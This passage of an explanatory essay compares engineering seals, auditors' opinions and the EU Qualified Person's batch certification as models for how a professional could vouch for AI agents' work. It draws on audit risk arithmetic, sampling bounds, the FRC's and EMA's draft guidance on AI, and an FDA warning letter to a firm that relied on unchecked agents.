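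The obvious legal answer is that an agent is not a person. NCEES's model law defines a person as an individual or a firm, though a Utah court would use Utah's own definitions. The developer could reply that the company running the agents is the person who prepared the plan. But then the company would have to be exempt from licensing, and designing drainage for the public is work that engineering licences exist to regulate.

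The developer could also argue that agents are only tools. Utah allows an engineer to seal plans they "personally prepared", and in Case 90-6 NSPE treated documents made with design software as the engineer's own. Applying this to the drainage design would be a stretch, because the engineer using the 1990 software still decided what to draw, while agents choose their own steps. An engineer who had only typed the one-line request would be claiming to have personally prepared a design they had never thought about.

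A legislature could settle the matter by adding agents' work to Utah's list. The word "thorough" would then be a problem, because the section on seals doesn't define it by a minimum number of hours or tests. That may matter little when a reviewer only occasionally sees an outside plan, but it could matter more with agents, which can produce as many plans as anyone is willing to seal.

Alabama's exception is narrower. Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents*, a seal can mean that the engineer reviewed a document "in sufficient depth to fully coordinate and assume responsibility" for it, but only if another licensed engineer or surveyor prepared it. All other work, including agents' designs, must meet conditions like those in NCEES's model rules, such as supervision and input before completion.

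The rules for adopting someone else's work are strictest when an engineer takes over from a colleague who has become unavailable, or adapts a standard design to a new site. NCEES's model rules let this successor take responsible charge by "performing all professional services", including building a complete design file with calculations and research into the building code. The successor may keep the old drafting if it accurately reflects the new work, and has the burden of proving compliance. NSPE similarly expects the new engineer to review all the calculations and be able to endorse the design. Under the model rule, the engineer could keep the drainage agents' drawings but not rely on their hydrology, so the developer would save little more than the drafting time.

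North Carolina offers a lighter option for small changes, according to a summary in *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance* from ACEC, an association of engineering companies. An engineer who revises someone else's sealed document can take responsibility for the revisions alone, often with a disclaimer next to the seal. In principle, an engineer could also certify only the parts of agents' work they had checked. But nobody would have vouched for the rest of the agents' design, whereas in North Carolina another engineer has already sealed the original document.

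### When the seal replaces the plan review

The engineer's thoroughness matters most where no official checks the plans afterwards. New York City lets licensed engineers and architects certify that their own plans comply with the building code. The Department of Buildings can then approve the work without a full examination, and it audits some of the plans later. The Ontario building department that gave sealed documents only a cursory review did something similar.

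Random audits of sealed plans show how reliable a seal is more directly than disciplinary records do. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Practice* reviews ten years of disciplinary actions against New York engineers, for violations ranging from missed continuing education to fraudulent filings. Such a list includes only engineers who were caught, and it doesn't give the total number of sealed plans. A random sample gives a failure rate, although it may count both a missing form and a missing fire exit as failures.

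Audits could also deter mass stamping. Suppose a city audits one in five self-certified plans at random, and each audit finds any serious fault. An engineer who seals one bad plan has an 80% chance of going undetected, but for one who seals 20 bad plans, the chance that none is detected is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. This is encouraging for agents' work, where one person might seal a great many designs. But if auditors miss half of the faults, that chance rises to 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%.

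### Seals used without permission

A city that relies on seals also has to know that the engineer really applied them. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* warns of a significant increase in misuse. Cases used to be rare and local, but complaints now involve design services bought through the freelance platforms Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, the misuse of three engineers' seals was traced to Bangladesh. In another, a supposed Maryland engineer lived in Ukraine and had no Maryland licence.

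Misuse can also start inside a firm. In April 2025, an application to build a public bathing place at an Oklahoma apartment complex named an engineer who had left the firm Ish & Associates in September 2023. The signature did not match the one on file, the seal appeared to have been altered, and the contact email belonged to the firm. The engineer complained in June. The state board proposed fines of $20,000 each for the firm and for Earnest Isch, who had no current engineering licence. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026) approved the fines.

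Florida's engineering board alleges that a man used his dead father's seal and forged his signature hundreds of times, ENR's *Florida Board* reports. He allegedly also renewed his father's credentials and changed the contact details to his own. An official who looked up the licence would presumably have found it in good standing.

None of these people needed AI, but agents could make the problem worse. The image of a seal is easy to copy, and an agent working from a firm's old drawings could reproduce one without anyone intending fraud, much as Callwood's template did. Maryland's board recommends digital signatures, which are harder to copy. NCEES's model rules require a digital signature to be under the engineer's sole control, so the key can't be stored where a firm's agents can use it.

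Maryland's board also recommends contacting every engineer named on a project to confirm that they took part, and owners and inspectors discover many cases when they try to do this. North Carolina expects engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions in work they have sealed, so the city could also use the phone call to ask the drainage engineer how much of the site will be paved and where that figure came from.

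## The auditor's opinion: assurance from tests and samples

NSPE objects to engineers sealing a finished design that they had no part in developing, but auditors have to work in much this way. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an independent auditor then tests them and signs an opinion for investors and lenders. Independence rules bar anyone who helped prepare the accounts from signing. An audit is therefore a close parallel to reviewing agents' work after it is finished, and auditors have spent decades working out how much checking justifies a signature when nobody can check everything.

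When American auditors give a clean opinion, they write that the company's accounts present fairly, in all material respects, its financial position and results. British auditors write that the accounts give "a true and fair view". Auditors in both countries claim only *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence.

Auditors also look only for *material* misstatements, meaning wrong or missing figures that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many auditors start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be £1 million for a company with a profit of £20 million. The accounts can then contain many small errors and still deserve a clean opinion, provided the errors total well under £1 million. A smaller error can still be material, for instance if it hides that the company has broken the terms of a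 loan.

The drainage engineer's form has no such threshold. A mislabelled pipe and an undersized culvert both make the plan incorrect, and the engineer has to decide alone which mistakes to look for.

### Ways of not vouching

An auditor who can't give a clean opinion chooses among three others, depending on whether the auditor found something wrong or couldn't get enough evidence, and on how far the problem spreads. Auditors call a problem "pervasive" if it affects so much of the accounts, or something so basic to them, that the reader can't set it aside.

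| | Material, but limited to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion: fair "except for" this item | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion: fair except for what the auditor could not check | Disclaimer: no opinion at all |

If a company overvalues the stock in one warehouse by £3 million and refuses to correct it, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. If it overvalues nearly everything it owns, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If a fire has destroyed most of its records, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. The auditor must give reasons in each case, so readers learn much more from a disclaimer than from the standard warning on an AI product that its answers may contain mistakes.

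The grades below a clean opinion influence companies even when auditors don't issue them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally refuses annual accounts from listed companies unless the opinion is clean, so a company has a strong reason to fix whatever the auditor objects to. This gives the auditor some bargaining power, even though the company pays the fee.

Engineers mostly have to choose between sealing and refusing. With a graded seal, the engineer could approve the drainage plan except for the eastern basin, where the agents' soil data can't be traced to a source. The city could then ask for test pits there. But engineers might attach the same long list of exceptions to every plan. Auditors avoid this mainly because a qualification is expensive for the client.

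### How a partner can sign for twenty people

An auditor working alone may check a small charity's books, but the audit of a large company might take 20 people 6,000 hours. The *engagement partner*, the person responsible for the audit and its report, might work 300 of those hours. These figures are illustrative, but a partner on a large audit sees only a fraction of the evidence first-hand.

The partner has the most influence at the planning stage. The partner and senior staff work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, and assign their most experienced people to those areas. Auditing standards require them to presume a risk of fraud in revenue, for example. Juniors do much of the routine testing. A senior reviews their working papers, a manager reviews the senior's work, and the partner concentrates on hard judgements, such as whether a struggling customer will pay its bills.

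The audit file has to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. It must contain enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. Before the report goes out, a second partner from outside the team reviews the main judgements. For a US listed company, the firm can't release its report until that reviewer approves.

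AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, has written guidance on an extreme version of this arrangement, in which the official who signs a government audit office's report may not be the person who leads the audit. The signing officer doesn't have to read the whole file, but must review the accounts, the draft report and, at suitable points during the work, key documents. Briefings and meetings with the engagement leader can help demonstrate involvement. Before dating the report, the officer has to "stand back" and decide whether they were involved enough to judge the team's conclusions. The leader's summary memorandum can support that decision, but the officer still has to be involved throughout the audit.

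By that standard, an engineer could not sign after reading only the drainage agents' two-page summary of their own work. One who set the task, checked the runoff coefficients halfway through and then read the critical pages might be able to sign, even without reading all 60 pages.

The Australian officer has an advantage over the engineer, though. The engagement leader and the managers and seniors below are also professionals with reputations to lose. Juniors can object if they think a figure looks wrong, and if they don't, the file will show whose work it was.

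Layers of review also work only if the reviewers miss different things. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, 0.8% of errors get past all of them, but if they all miss the same errors, 20% do. A consulting firm could copy the audit hierarchy by having some agents check others, but copies of the same model probably miss many of the same errors.

In the UK, the partner signs in their own name on the firm's behalf. In the US, the firm signs and discloses the partner's name in a separate filing. The evidence on whether naming partners improves audits is mixed.

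### The audit risk model

To decide how much testing is enough, auditors use a simple model:

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor fails to notice. It has three factors. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks, such as a second person approving payments, fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, but can reduce detection risk by testing more.

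Suppose an auditor wants audit risk to be no higher than 5%. The auditor cautiously puts inherent risk at 100% and believes the company's controls would catch half the material misstatements. Then 0.05 = 1.00 × 0.50 × detection risk, so detection risk can be at most 10%. The maximum would be 5% if the controls caught none of the misstatements, and 25% if they caught 80%.

The 5% is the share of all audited companies whose misstatements the auditor misses. How far a reader can trust a clean opinion also depends partly on whether companies correct the misstatements that auditors find. Among 100 companies like this one, 50 would still have misstated accounts after their own controls had been applied, and auditors would catch 45 of them and miss five. If the 45 companies correct their accounts, all 100 receive clean opinions, and five of those opinions are wrong. If the 45 refuse, only 55 companies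 receive clean opinions, and the five wrong ones make up 9% of them.

The model is more useful for planning than for measurement. The percentages are judgements, and many auditors use only "high", "moderate" and "low". The factors can also rise together. For example, a finance director who is inflating sales may override the controls and forge the invoices that the auditor asks to see.

The same three factors apply to the drainage design: how likely the agents are to make a serious mistake, how likely the automatic checks are to miss it, and how likely the engineer is to then miss it too. An engineer who doesn't know how often the agents make serious mistakes should probably assume a 100% chance of one, as the cautious auditor does. If the automatic checks catch half of the serious mistakes, the engineer has to catch nine out of ten of the rest to reach the 5% target, which is hard when reading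 60 pages against a deadline.

### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who wants to know whether a company's invoices are right can test a random sample. If a share *p* of all the invoices is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the auditor can't yet rule out with 95% confidence:

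$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty clean invoices therefore put the error rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%. A single wrong invoice among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. The total number of invoices hardly matters once it is large, so an auditor learns about as much from 300 random invoices when the total is three million as when it is 30,000.

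Detection risk determines how many invoices to test. If this sample were the auditor's only test, ruling out a 5% error rate would take 59 error-free invoices at a detection risk of 5%, 45 at 10%, and 28 at 25%. Good controls allow a higher detection risk, so they can halve the testing. But auditing standards require some direct testing of every material class of transactions, however good the controls look.

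The size of an error matters as well as how often errors occur. Auditors therefore often sample pounds instead of invoices, which makes an invoice for £100,000 a hundred times as likely to come up as one for £1,000. They may also test every item above a certain amount.

### Why agents' work is harder to sample

Invoices suit sampling unusually well because each is a separate item, a mistake in one often has little to do with mistakes in others, and an auditor can usually tell if an invoice is wrong by comparing it with the order and the delivery note. Agents' work can lack all three of these properties.

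Even where agents do produce thousands of separate items, the bound may be too loose to rule out rare disasters. An agent that takes 50,000 actions a month could get nearly 500 wrong and still have an error rate below 1%. That may be fine for typing mistakes, but not if one of the 500 deletes a client's database. An agent that does something disastrous once in 1,000 actions has a 74% chance of passing a 300-item check, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean items. Auditors can test every large invoice because the amount is printed on each one, but the riskiest items in an agent's work can be harder to pick out. In the drainage report, the share of the site that will be paved is one small number on an early page, and it doesn't look more dangerous than the others.

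That number also links the later errors together. An engineer might pick 60 pipes at random, compare each with the flow the agents calculated for it, and find every one big enough. But the flows are all at least a quarter too low, so checking 600 pipes in the same way would be no better. Statisticians estimate how many independent items a grouped sample is worth with this formula:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

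Here *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group. If an engineer checks 300 pipes from five designs, 60 from each, and *ρ* is 0.5, the sample gives as much information as about ten independent pipes. Finding no errors in ten independent pipes only puts the error rate below 26%. If *ρ* is 1, the sample is equivalent to five independent pipes. Even five may be too high if one model produced all five designs, because it could misread the same kind of drawing every time.

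It isn't obvious what to count, either. If a 60-page report has ten mistakes, each on a different page, 17% of its pages are faulty. If the report contains 6,000 figures and those are counted instead, the same ten mistakes give an error rate of 0.2%. A consultant could make the design look poor or excellent by choosing the unit.

Omissions are harder to catch by sampling, because no sample can include a page that the agents never wrote. A reviewer who started from the regulations would notice the safety features missing from the design in NSPE's Case 24-2, but one who looked closely at randomly chosen drawings might not. Auditors have the same difficulty with debts that a company has left out of its accounts, so they check payments made after the year end to see whether the company owed the money at year end.

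Finally, the arithmetic holds only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer spots only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*nd*). For sixty apparently clean items, the bound is about 10% if the reviewer spots half of the errors, but about 50% if the reviewer spots one in ten. The reviewer usually doesn't know *d*, which may be quite low for work that reads fluently or for a layout unlike any the reviewer has designed.

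### The UK regulator's answer

Audit firms now face these problems in their own work, because they use AI to test their clients' accounts. On 30 March 2026, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance for them on generative and agentic AI. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first on the subject from any audit regulator and stresses that it is not a response to bad audits.

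The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) begins with three risks. The first is deficient output. The tool may invent facts, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. In systems with many components, one component can also magnify a small error made by another. An agentic system may also compress its record of the task to save space and gradually lose track of what the auditor asked for.

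A second risk is that an auditor may misuse good output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises what it finds. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts and never looks for other obligations.

The third risk is that a firm's methodology allows auditors to conclude more from the tool than auditing standards permit. This could easily happen when AI replaces sampling. In remarks published as *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, described firms using AI to assess complete sets of journal entries, the individual records from which accounts are built. Examining every entry removes the risk of drawing an unlucky sample, but a tool that recognises only half of the wrong entries will still miss the other half. The FRC warns that the result for any one entry may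 be less conclusive than a traditional test.

The FRC suggests four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output: careful system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Certification means that the firm evaluates a tool for a particular use before audit teams rely on it. The firm usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so testing the output matters more. Tests should cover ordinary cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses.

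Human oversight takes place at *control points*, where the system stops for a person to review an intermediate result or authorise the next step. A firm can set these for when certain results are ready, before the system takes certain actions, or after a set amount of time or activity. The FRC notes that errors can multiply if nobody catches them early, which is another reason to make the drainage agents stop once they have chosen the runoff coefficients.

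The FRC lets firms rely more on certifying an AI tool and less on reviewing its output, or the reverse. Less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it. Auditors who write their own prompts should probably review the output more, because the firm can't have tested every prompt in advance. A firm may accept a higher risk of deficient output if the AI procedure would still reduce the overall audit risk more than the alternatives.

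The guidance sets no numerical limits, but the trade could follow the audit risk model. Suppose a firm will accept a 5% chance that an output is deficient and the reviewer misses it. If half of the tool's outputs are deficient, the reviewer can miss only 10% of the deficient ones, but if 10% are deficient, the reviewer can miss half of them. The reviewer's job should be easier in the second case, though people who rarely find a fault may well stop looking carefully.

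The test results would have to support such a figure. 300 test cases without a failure show a failure rate below about 1% by the sampling bound, but only for the version tested and for cases like those in the test. The FRC advises firms to consider recertifying a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, or when they put it to a materially different use. A firm whose supplier replaces the model every few weeks could spend a lot of time recertifying its tools.

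In one of the FRC's worked examples, a hypothetical firm uses a tool to summarise board minutes and help auditors look for risks, and the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considered building a more complex system that might need less review, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

The second example leaves much more to the tool. It reads a company's sales contracts, extracts terms that could lead to mistakes in recorded revenue, and gives each contract a risk score. The auditor then tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the individual scores, but the tool is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a human, and the auditor checks whether the overall result fits what they know about the company. The FRC considers performance in testing "a good proxy" for performance in use.

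That is reasonable if the test contracts resemble the client's. But the most worrying mistakes would be risky contracts that the tool scores low, because the auditor has less reason to open them. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs of this while testing the high-scoring contracts. Auditors could also check a random sample of the low-scoring ones. If they checked 60 and found no problems, they could infer that less than about 5% of the low-scoring contracts were risky. Having the tool refer uncertain cases to a human is a weaker safeguard, because language models can give wrong answers in confident language. The hypothetical firm does at least test whether the tool refers some deliberately ambiguous cases.

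The FRC announced that "the human auditor is always accountable," meaning both the firm and the partner, whom UK regulators call a Responsible Individual. Yet the guidance is aimed at firms' central technical teams, which build and certify the tools. In both worked examples, the audit file records how the audit team used the tool, and the central team keeps the rest of the documentation. A partner may therefore sign an opinion that depends on tests they didn't run and may never have read. Partners already rely on their firm's quality systems in this way for other software and for staff training. With agents, though, the central team's tests may be replacing the review that a senior and a manager used to do.

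Practitioners quoted in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), welcomed the guidance but found gaps. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it, got only a paragraph. The FRC mentions it elsewhere, including in its advice on control points, but leaves firms to find their own ways of preventing it. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI tools in auditing are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that smaller firms don't have the specialist teams the FRC has in mind.

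### The US position

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US listed companies and inspects the firms that do them, has not issued comparable guidance. In November 2026, its page *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed technology as a research project. Staff plan to write guidance on how auditors should use "super intelligence" and respond to their clients' use of it. The term probably comes from President Trump's September order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

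The PCAOB has been studying the subject for more than two years. In July 2024, it reported that auditors and companies made limited use of generative AI but that this was changing quickly (PCAOB, 2024). By November 2025, board member Christina Ho was saying publicly that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed clear principles for model validation, documentation and quality control (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The board got new leadership in February 2026. In letters that spring, auditors pressed the board for guidance, and the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group to provide it (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

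The PCAOB's new chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but believes it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Technology and data are among the six goals in the draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 that the board released for comment in July, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents audit firms.

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid on AI for auditors of financial statements. Half of it covers auditors' own tools and the other covers clients' use of AI (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. If agents keep a client's books, the auditor is signing for agents' work even if nobody in the audit firm uses AI.

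US auditors, though, mostly have to apply rules written for other tools and for people. CalCPA, California's association of accountants, says AI tools are widely deployed but largely governed by existing standards. Firms also have to prepare for QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on their quality-control systems, which takes effect on 15 December 2026 with amendments the board adopted in September. A firm could use those systems to certify its AI tools, much as the FRC expects British firms to do under their own quality-management standard.

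Enforcement may come before the guidance. In November the PCAOB created five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). A US partner who lets agents test a client's invoices must therefore decide under the general standards how much of the agents' work to review, and may not learn whether they reviewed enough until an inspection or a disciplinary case.

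## The Qualified Person: releasing a batch made by a controlled process

Unlike auditors, who test finished accounts, the *Qualified Person* (QP) who certifies each batch of medicine in the European Union relies mainly on evidence about how the factory makes the product. A batch is the output of one production run, for instance 500,000 tablets. If engineers could sign for agents' work in a similar way, they might not need to read all 60 pages of a drainage design. They would need good evidence that the agents' process produces sound designs, and a reliable list of whatever went wrong this time.

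### The office

An EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), requires any company with a manufacturing authorisation to have the services of at least one QP. Under Article 49, a QP normally needs a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, plus two years of practical experience in analysing and testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. The QP certifies in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements, and the register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years.

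The European Parliament and Council left punishment to the member states, which must enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Member states may suspend a QP temporarily as soon as proceedings begin, before fault is established. A small manufacturer with only one QP would then have to stop releasing medicines until it found another. This dependence gives QPs some power to refuse a doubtful batch, although the company that wants the batch shipped usually pays their salary.

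### What the QP must ensure personally

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the working rules. It is part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for running a medicines factory. Before certifying a batch, the QP must personally ensure three things, none of which requires looking at a tablet or a laboratory result: that the company's authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any extra duties in national law, and that the register records the certification.

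The QP is responsible for another 21 points, but trained staff or outside companies may do the work. The points cover subjects such as the supply chain, audits of the sites involved, the completeness of the production records, the test results and open complaints. One point is that all manufacturing and testing processes "remain in the validated state". To *validate* a process, a manufacturer runs it under defined conditions, traditionally for three batches in a row, and shows that the product meets its specification each time. The manufacturer then keeps the equipment, settings and ingredients within the tested limits, and evaluates the effect of any change.

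No QP could verify all 21 points alone for every batch. The European Commission accepts that QPs have to rely on the company's quality system, including its procedures, training and internal inspections, but expects them to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". QPs also need detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, and should be able to prove that they have kept their training up to date.

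The certificate is mostly a claim about procedure. The QP certifies that every manufacturing stage complied fully with GMP and with the marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell the medicine. The company that holds this authorisation is ultimately responsible for whether the medicine is safe and works. The QP also makes an indirect claim about content, because the authorisation includes a specification that the finished tablets must meet.

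### One batch of tablets

Suppose a factory makes 500,000 paracetamol tablets. Operators weigh the ingredients, turn the powder into granules, dry them, press them into tablets and seal the tablets in blister packs. They enter each step in the batch record, along with checks such as weighing a few tablets every 15 minutes.

The record for this batch shows that the dryer ran at 66°C for ten minutes, although the company had validated drying only up to 60°C. Manufacturers call such a departure from the approved process a *deviation*. An investigator traces the deviation to a faulty temperature sensor, which a technician replaces. The QP may still certify the batch if the tablets meet their registered specifications and a risk assessment shows that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. Because the heat may have shortened the tablets' shelf life, the company should also consider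 adding the batch to its stability programme, in which the laboratory stores samples and retests them over time.

The laboratory tests perhaps a few dozen tablets for their paracetamol content, their impurities and how fast they dissolve. Testing destroys the tablets, so nobody can test all 500,000, and a small sample is weak evidence about rare faults, as it is when an auditor samples invoices. The tablet results are more informative than the invoice checks because every tablet came from the same powder and went through a process that the company has shown to produce uniform tablets.

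By the time the file reaches the QP, other people have reviewed the batch record, closed the investigation and approved the laboratory results. Most of the file confirms that things went as usual. The QP reads the deviation report closely and checks whether any supplier, machine or method has changed since the last batch, and whether any complaint or recall affects this one. If satisfied, the QP signs the register, and the warehouse can move the tablets from quarantine into saleable stock.

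So the QP mainly vouches for a validated process and its exceptions, and doesn't remake or retest the product. When several factories share the work, a QP at each EU site confirms the steps done there, and the QPs must agree in writing on who judges the effect of any deviation.

The rules require more testing where the EU has less reason to trust the oversight of the factory. If a batch comes from a country without a mutual recognition or similar agreement, the QP must ensure that it has been fully analysed inside the EU, including measurement of at least all the active substances. The QP must still ensure that the foreign factory followed GMP, because tests can detect only the defects they are designed to detect.

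Relying on the process can also fail if the process is bad. In 2018 regulators learned that valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, from one Chinese manufacturer contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The NDMA had begun to form after the manufacturer changed its process in 2012, and the routine tests weren't designed to find it. QPs had presumably certified many of the contaminated batches with all the paperwork in order.

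NDMA belongs to a group of chemicals called nitrosamines. According to GMP-Publishing, an earlier work plan of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled an update of Annex 16 for the end of 2025, in response to recommendations on nitrosamines. The current plan, EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), lists no revision of Annex 16 up to the end of 2028. Inspectors will, however, monitor the wider reform of EU medicines law that the European Commission (2023) proposed.

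### Which AI models may take part

In July 2025, European regulators published *Annex 22*, a six-page draft on AI in medicines factories. A group of EU inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates. *Annex 22* covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and calls these uses *critical*. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would be an example.

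A model in critical use would have to be *static*, meaning it does not keep learning during use, and *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produces the same output. This excludes generative AI and large language models, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies could use them for other work, but qualified staff would always be responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose.

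Permitted models would go through something like process validation. Before testing starts, an expert in the process approves a description of the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and sets the scores it must reach. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, a camera system that replaces them must catch at least 90%, so the company first needs to measure how well its inspectors do. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that most organisations have never measured this.

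The test data must also be independent of the training data. If a company divides one collection of vial images into a training set and a test set, the developers must never have had access to the test images, and the company must log who opens them. Otherwise the camera might do well on images it was effectively trained on and badly on new ones. Once the camera is in use, the company must monitor its performance, which could drop if the lighting deteriorates, for instance, and decide after every change whether to retest it.

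Like the UK's audit guidance, the draft lets human review make up for some of this testing, but it treats the reviewer as part of the process. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must define that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor how consistently the person performs. For a critical process or a lightly tested model, someone may have to review every output. The engineering boards also want engineers to review AI output carefully, but they don't ask anyone to measure how well the engineers do it.

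### A ban under review

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) notes on a February meeting with industry. Trade associations there wanted more flexibility, potentially including the use of language models in critical applications under a "robust risk-based framework". The regulators took no position. In April an EMA official, Brendan Cuddy, told a conference that one of the main themes in the comments was that the guidance should not categorically prohibit specific technologies (Paris, 2026, in *European GMP Regulations*).

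Lifting the ban might not help much, because Drapeau argues that language models would struggle to meet four of the draft's other requirements:

- **Independent test data.** A company can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- **Explanations.** A language model's account of its own reasoning is more output, and may not describe how it reached the answer.
- **Confidence scores.** The probability a model assigns to its next word is not the probability that the answer is correct.
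- **Change control.** A vendor can alter a model that it hosts, perhaps without the manufacturer noticing.

The first and last points are serious but not always decisive. The draft lets companies collect test data after training, so a manufacturer could test a model on deviations that happened after its release. A manufacturer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can also keep the model unchanged. Neither measure would make the model's explanations or confidence scores more reliable.

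EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how well guardrails can prevent or catch fabricated data, how they could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how much human oversight companies would still need. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA may relax the ban, but acknowledges that EMA has not said so.

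Under the work plan, the inspectors are due to deliver a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft in early November, so the exclusion of language models remained a proposal.

### The firm whose agent did not mention validation

The United States has no QP. Instead, the manufacturer's quality unit approves or rejects each batch. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, its procedures and its master production records, the templates that staff follow for every batch. It had not checked that these documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. Its quality unit had also failed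 to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

The firm had distributed its products without validating the process. When the inspectors raised this, the firm said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether AI systems were themselves medical devices, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). The FDA did not forbid the Michigan firm to use agents again, but if the firm resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent that helps with GMP work.

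This case illustrates why the reviewer's training matters. Someone who carefully read every document the agents wrote might still not have noticed the missing validation. A QP would know to ask for it, because the validated state is one of the 21 points. The case is poor evidence that AI makes competent manufacturers careless, because the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

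### Would this work for agents?

Signing for a process and its exceptions is attractive for agents' work because one person could sign for a lot of it. But the QP's signature depends on the process staying much the same. Drapeau describes the validated state as "a claim about continuity", meaning that earlier test results still count because the current system is close enough to the one the company tested. An agent may do the same task differently each time, and its vendor may replace the underlying model within months.

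The varying routes are probably the smaller problem. Manufacturers already validate cell-based tests, whose results vary, and they rely on people, who vary even more. They need to know how large the variation is and whether it stays within acceptable limits. The drainage consultants could have their agents design the same subdivision 20 times and compare the pipe sizes. If the pipes were big enough every time, it might not matter that the agents had worked in a different order or used different software.

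Exceptions would be harder to notice. The tablet factory caught its deviation because the dryer had a temperature limit and an instrument that recorded the temperature. Agents that choose their own steps have no set procedure to deviate from, so when they misread the paved area, the error looks like an ordinary step in the log. The consultants would have to set limits on the results instead. For example, their software could flag any design whose paved share differs by more than five percentage points from the share in the developer's land-use plan. That would catch the agents' 30%, since the plan shows 50%. But someone has to think of each limit in advance, and the NDMA in valsartan went unnoticed for years because nobody had thought to test for it.

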